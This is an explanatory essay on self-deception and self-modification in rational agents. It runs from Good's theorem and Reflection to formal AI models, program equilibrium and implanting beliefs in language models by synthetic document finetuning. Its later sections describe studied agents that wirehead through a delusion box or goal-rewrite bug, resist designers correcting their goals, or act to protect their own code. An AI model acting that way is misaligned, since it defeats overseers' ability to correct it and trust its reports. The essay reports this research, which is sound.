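The statistician I. J. Good proved more generally in 1967 that evidence that takes no resources to gather never lowers the expected utility of an agent that responds to it rationally. This holds for decisions against nature, in which nobody else is responding to the agent. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Ramsey had the idea earlier, in an unpublished note, and identifies a 1931 article by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

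Suppose the agent can have a free survey before deciding whether to buy the insurance. Surveyors find faulty wiring in 20% of houses. The risk of fire is 40% in those houses and 2.5% in the others, which averages to the original 10%. Without the survey, the agent declines the cover and expects to lose 10. With the survey, it pays 15 for cover if the wiring is faulty, and otherwise goes without and expects to lose 2.5. Its average cost falls to 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5.

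The proof works the same way. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the agent can still do what it would have done without it, so its best action given that evidence is at least as good. This remains true on average:

Σ P(*e*) × (expected utility of the best act given *e*) ≥ expected utility of the best act now,

where the sum runs over every possible piece of evidence *e*.

Similar reasoning counts against rewriting a credence. If an agent changes its credence from 10% to 30%, its successor will make the insurance decision and may choose differently. Judged by the agent's present credences, no choice is better than the one it would have made itself, so the successor can at best do equally well.

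Good's proof needs several conditions, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists. The most important here is act-state independence, which means that the agent's actions don't change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1984 that this condition can fail in games. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false".

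Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, mention games in which moving first is an advantage and the second player is worse off for seeing the first move. In the output game, for example, firm 2 earns 1/9 if neither firm sees the other's choice, but only 1/16 if firm 1 knows that firm 2 will see firm 1's output before choosing its own. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that extra information can hurt in almost any game, unless one restricts how the game may change.

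### Whether to trust the mind one will have

An agent that plans to change its credences also has to decide how much to trust the credences it will have afterwards. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called *Reflection*, which tells people to treat their future selves as experts. If *A* is a proposition, it requires that

credence now in *A*, supposing that one's later credence in *A* will be *r*, = *r*.

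The insurance buyer waiting for a survey obeys this. The buyer expects to end up with a credence in fire of either 0.4 or 0.025, and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, equals the buyer's present credence of 0.1.

The Reflection principle gives bad advice to someone who expects their beliefs to go wrong. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects several examples. In one, due to David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. According to Reflection, someone who is sure they will take LSQ tonight should already be 99% confident that they can fly. Briggs adds the example of William James University, where all the professors think people can choose their beliefs. An agnostic applicant is 90% confident that studying there would make them believe in God, but enrolling is hardly evidence that God exists.

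The mayor who is about to use a machine to give herself a credence of 0.8 in war is in the same position. If she followed Reflection, she would become 80% confident of war before using the machine, and so would no longer need it.

Briggs keeps the principle for people who are certain that they will update by the standard rule on true evidence. Everyone else should subtract a correction, *D*, for how much too high they expect the later credence to be:

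credence now in *A*, supposing that one's later credence will be *r*, = *r* − *D*.

Suppose a magician friend is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you about a coin toss. You are 90% sure that he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he will guess. If he reports heads, he is 95% likely to be right, so *D* is 0.05. For the mayor, *D* is 0.6 if a credence of 0.8 could come only from the machine, because learning that she will have it leaves her present credence at 0.2. If it were equally likely to come from the machine or from a good intelligence report, learning that she was going to be 80% confident should make her 50% confident now, so *D* would be 0.3.

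Van Fraassen defended Reflection by showing that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who breaks it. The mayor will sell a £1 bet on war for 20p today and buy one back for 80p tomorrow. The two payouts cancel, so she loses 60p whether or not war comes. Briggs replies that some people are open to such losses because their beliefs contradict each other, while others, like the mayor, only expect their future beliefs to be unreliable and may be right to expect it. The mayor still loses the 60p, so she would be wise to lock up her money before she uses the machine.

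Another example, from Frank Arntzenius, suggests that merely being able to edit memories can cast doubt on accurate ones. Monks toss a coin to decide whether to take a traveller to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks will replace the memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. A traveller walking through the mountains knows that this is the mountain route, but also that on arrival they will be only 50% confident of it, because they would remember mountains either way. A house seller who owned memory-altering technology could similarly doubt a figure he had actually read, unless he kept a log of every change, which the buyer could then ask to see.

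### Keeping a false belief in one place

The insurance example involved a single decision, but people use most of their beliefs in many decisions. Suppose the house seller raises his credence that he owes 250 from 0 to *c*. His lowest price rises to 200 + 50*c*, and his expected gain from the sale becomes 50*c* − 25*c*².

Suppose the same credence also affects *n* other decisions. In each, someone offers him a policy that would pay off the extra 50 if he turned out to owe it, at a price equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. He buys it whenever the price is below 50*c*, and since he doesn't owe the extra 50, this wastes 25*c*² on average. His total gain is

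50*c* − 25(1 + *n*)*c*²,

which is highest when *c* = 1/(1 + *n*).

| Other decisions affected (*n*) | Most profitable credence in 250 | Gain at that credence | Gain if he is certain of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 5 | −75 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 2.5 | −200 |

If the buyer can see the seller's credence, a small enough distortion always benefits the seller in this example, because the price of the house rises in proportion to the error, while the waste the error causes grows with its square. But becoming completely certain is worthwhile only if the belief has almost no influence on anything else.

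Nate Soares tried to do this in his own mind. His essay *Dark Arts of Rationality* defends "intentional compartmentalization", keeping useful false beliefs for particular occasions. When he feels out of his depth in a technical subject, he treats "Nothing is Beyond My Grasp" as a certainty, though he normally gives it only a moderate probability. When he is studying, he tells himself that his willpower does not run out, though he still thinks it does. He argues that people cannot simply decide to be motivated, so they sometimes have to trick themselves. He warns readers to check these beliefs against their real ones and "not to let incorrect beliefs leak out of their compartments".

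Soares also describes a riskier technique, in which the false belief takes over a person's intuitions entirely. He had convinced himself intuitively that there was a hard limit of 15 years before a dangerous artificial intelligence arrived, though his considered estimate was much vaguer and ran to decades. Intuitions guide people whenever they aren't paying attention, so a belief like this affects many decisions. He does not recommend the technique to others, and mentions guilt and intense stress as possible side effects.

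By his own account, he never fully believes what is in the compartments. His attitude toward it seems closer to acceptance, which may be enough to get someone through a difficult textbook. It would not be enough for the house seller. A seller who regularly audits his compartments can still consult his real beliefs when the buyer makes a final offer of 210. If he hides the truth from himself so well that he can't reach it during the sale, he can't audit his compartments either.

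One reader of the essay suggested wearing an amulet to mark when the special beliefs were in force. Another thought Soares could get the same motivation by concentrating on the task in front of him, without fooling himself. Soares seems to have come to a view like the second reader's. A note now at the top of the essay disclaims it and says that people can get all the benefits "without once compromising your epistemics".

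Software might be better than people at keeping the belief it bargains with separate from its other beliefs. A program could give its bargaining module the figure 250 and its budgeting module the figure 200. The buyer would still need to know that the budgeting module couldn't override the bargaining module and accept 210.

### Models of agents that rewrite themselves

Computer scientists have studied self-modification mainly because they worry that an artificial agent might change its own goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) consider an agent that chooses an action at every step, along with either the policy that will select its next action or the utility function that the next policy will serve. They don't model changes to beliefs separately. But the agent could adopt a policy of buying insurance as if the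 risk of fire were 30%, so their results also apply to false beliefs that affect only what the agent does.

The behavior of an agent that can rewrite itself depends on how it evaluates the future. An *ignorant* agent predicts its future as if it would always follow its present policy. It would expect to keep refusing overpriced insurance even after a rewrite that made it buy some. It is therefore indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident.

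A *hedonistic* agent judges each future outcome by the goals it will have at the time. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its goal of winning with one that gives every outcome the maximum score. A hedonistic agent does this and no longer prefers winning to losing.

A *realistic* agent foresees how a change would affect its later actions, and judges the results by the goals it has now. It leaves the chess command alone because its successor would play badly. It also keeps its credence in fire at 10%, because a successor that believed 30% would overpay for insurance. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally by its original goals. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its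 calculations. (The same stability has drawbacks. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its goals.)

The proof requires the agent to choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that small mistakes in choosing can compound. An agent that discounts the future gives little weight to damage far in the future, so it may accept a rewrite that causes it. The worst-case loss at step *t* is roughly ε/γ^(*t* − 1), where ε is the largest mistake the agent makes in a single choice and γ is the weight it gives to the next step compared with the present one. Suppose γ is 0.9, ε is 0.01 and the agent can gain at most 10 in total. The loss could reach 0.1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 67.

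Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly inaccurate beliefs don't deteriorate in this way. They lose something, but the possible loss does not grow over time. This suggests that carelessness about its rewrites may harm a self-modifying agent more than a small error in a credence would.

### Agents that falsify what they see

An agent might also deceive itself by tampering with its evidence. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the world that changes the agent's observations however the agent chooses. They ask which of four kinds of agent would use it.

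A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximize a reward signal between 0 and 1 that is part of what it observes. Suppose it thinks that, with probability *P*, there is a box it can program to show a reward of 1 at every step. If the box exists and the agent doesn't use it, the agent expects an average reward of *r*. Its expected average reward is then at least *P* if it tries to use the box and at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*) if it doesn't. The agent will therefore try to use the box if *P* is above 1/(2 − *r*), which is two thirds when *r* is one half.

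An agent that wants to see signs that it has reached a goal will also use the box. So will an agent that wants to predict its observations correctly, since it can use the box to give itself predictable ones. Ring and Orseau argue that only an agent that wants to learn about the world will avoid using the box constantly, because it can't learn anything new from it.

These agents don't all end up with false beliefs. The reinforcement-learning agent changes only its reward signal and can still see everything else, so it may know exactly what it has done. The goal-seeking and predicting agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe the world. Each agent gains because its designers defined success by what it observes, not because anyone else reacts to its delusion.

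Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, therefore proposes that designers define an agent's goals in terms of the world model it learns. He gives the example of his dogs, which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be happy, and making himself see happy dogs would not help them. An agent of this kind, like the house seller, cares about something outside its own mind, so it has a reason to falsify its beliefs only if doing so changes the world.

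### When the world can read the agent's code

Whether self-modification can change the world in this way depends on an assumption built into each model.

| Model | What the agent can change | Can the world respond to the change itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | Its future policy or goals | No |
| Tětek and colleagues | Its future policy or goals | No |
| Ring and Orseau, first model | What it observes | No, the world beyond the box can't read the box's program |
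| Ring and Orseau, second model | What it observes, and its own code | Yes, the world can read and rewrite the code |

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations can depend on its other actions but not on its self-modifications. They call this assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if outsiders cannot access the agent's internals. But it rules out the house sale, in which the buyer reads the seller's belief and bases the offer on it.

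Suppose the seller is a realistic agent and the buyer can read his code. If the seller leaves himself alone, he expects to gain nothing. If he installs a belief in 250, or a policy of refusing anything less, he expects to gain 25 as measured by his present goals. He will therefore rewrite himself. The same reasoning would lead him to leave himself alone if the buyer could not read his code. Parfit's robbery victim reasons this way when he takes the drug in front of the robber.

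*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies agents whose code the environment can read but not rewrite, using a test called the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains it, an agent can earn more than it could in any other way by making itself permanently unable to choose. A utility-maximizing agent accepts. If it is wrong about the offer, it gets almost nothing and can't undo the change. The house seller takes a smaller risk of the same kind, because if he installs a belief in 250 and the buyer can't read it, he will refuse good offers for no benefit.

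In Ring and Orseau's second model, the environment can also rewrite the agent. They argue that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box would then behave like an agent that wants only to survive, because only a change to its code could interrupt its stream of perfect rewards. The environment is responding to the agent's code, but in a way that gives the agent a reason to protect itself rather than to bargain.

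Without the assumption, the agent again has a motive to modify itself, but not specifically to adopt a false belief. A seller whose code the buyer can read could instead install the policy of refusal and still budget accurately.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, a concept for games in which players make this kind of commitment. Each player submits a program to play the game and cannot change it afterwards. Each program can read the other's source code before choosing an action.

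In the prisoner's dilemma used for Gauthier's theory, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If the other player submits the same program, both cooperate and get 2/3. If the other player submits anything else, the first program defects and the other player gets at most 1/3. When both submit it, neither can gain by changing programs, so they cooperate without needing false beliefs, even though they play only once.

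Comparing texts is fragile, because an extra space is enough to make both programs defect. Being able to read code also doesn't determine who gets the better deal. Suppose the buyer values the house at 280. The seller submits a program that accepts 250 from one particular buyer program and refuses every offer from any other. The buyer submits that program, which offers 250 to this particular seller program and walks away from any other. Neither player can gain by changing programs, but the same is true if we replace 250 with 205 or 275. Both players can commit themselves, so they are back in a game like chicken.

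Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out that such commitments run into trouble if a player can't inspect all of the other's code, or if someone can alter it after the inspection. They study a different ability that artificial agents might have, which is to prove that they have forgotten something. A program can run inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer chip that keeps its contents private and lets outsiders verify which code it is running. If that code deletes a piece of information, the other side can rely on the information being gone. (The seal isn't perfect, and researchers have extracted secrets from such chips by measuring things like timing.)

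An agent's ability to erase its own memories could help with a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. An agent could inspect the information and then provably forget it unless the agent's owner bought it. Schlegel and Sun assume that the agent remembers having chosen to forget, and that the other players see it do so. The agent loses the information but doesn't come to believe anything false.

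The house seller could delete the balance from his memory before the buyer arrived, but he would notice the gap. If he would have erased a balance of 200 and kept one of 250, he and the buyer could infer from the gap that he owed 200. To avoid this, he would have to adopt a policy of forgetting the balance whatever it was, even if he would have liked the buyer to know it.

### Facts that trainers implant

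Researchers have begun to implant false claims in language models, which provides a real example of what an edited belief might be like. In a method called synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes many documents, such as news reports and textbook passages, that take a false claim for granted. The researchers then train another model on these documents as if they were ordinary text. The researchers choose the claim, rather than the model being trained.

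Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, found that finetuning a model on synthetic documents could make it believe all but the most implausible claims. One use they proposed is to give a model the false belief that a certain easily detected action would serve a badly behaved system's purposes. A model with such purposes would then reveal them by taking that action.

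A model might repeat a claim from its training without believing it, much as an actor repeats lines. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to tell the difference in *Believe It or Not*. They tested three things:

1. **Whether the model uses the claim elsewhere.** They asked questions several logical steps away from the claim, such as rough numerical estimates that depend on it.
2. **Whether the claim survives a challenge.** They told the model to examine its own views critically, or argued with it directly.
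3. **Whether the model represents the claim as it represents things it knows.** They used *linear probes*, simple statistical classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones by looking at the model's internal activity.

Claims did badly on these tests when the researchers merely stated them in the model's instructions or inserted them by directly editing a few of its internal connections. Claims taught by training on documents often behaved like real knowledge on all three tests. The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic facts about the world. Models gave these up more easily, and the probes could distinguish them from the models' real knowledge.

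The first two tests are ones a dispositionalist would use, and the third is closer to what a representationalist would look for. There is a good case that a model that passes all three believes what its trainers implanted, at least as far as belief is a matter of inference, stability and internal representation. The tests don't show whether it has the feelings that Schwitzgebel counts as part of belief.

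A mortgage balance of 250 is consistent with a model's general knowledge about the world, so trainers could probably implant a belief in it. Someone selling houses through a language model could train a copy to believe the figure, keep the original, and delete the copy after the sale. The owner would know the true balance throughout and would have no memories to restore. But a model that holds a belief firmly under questioning might still give it up after seeing the bank's statement.
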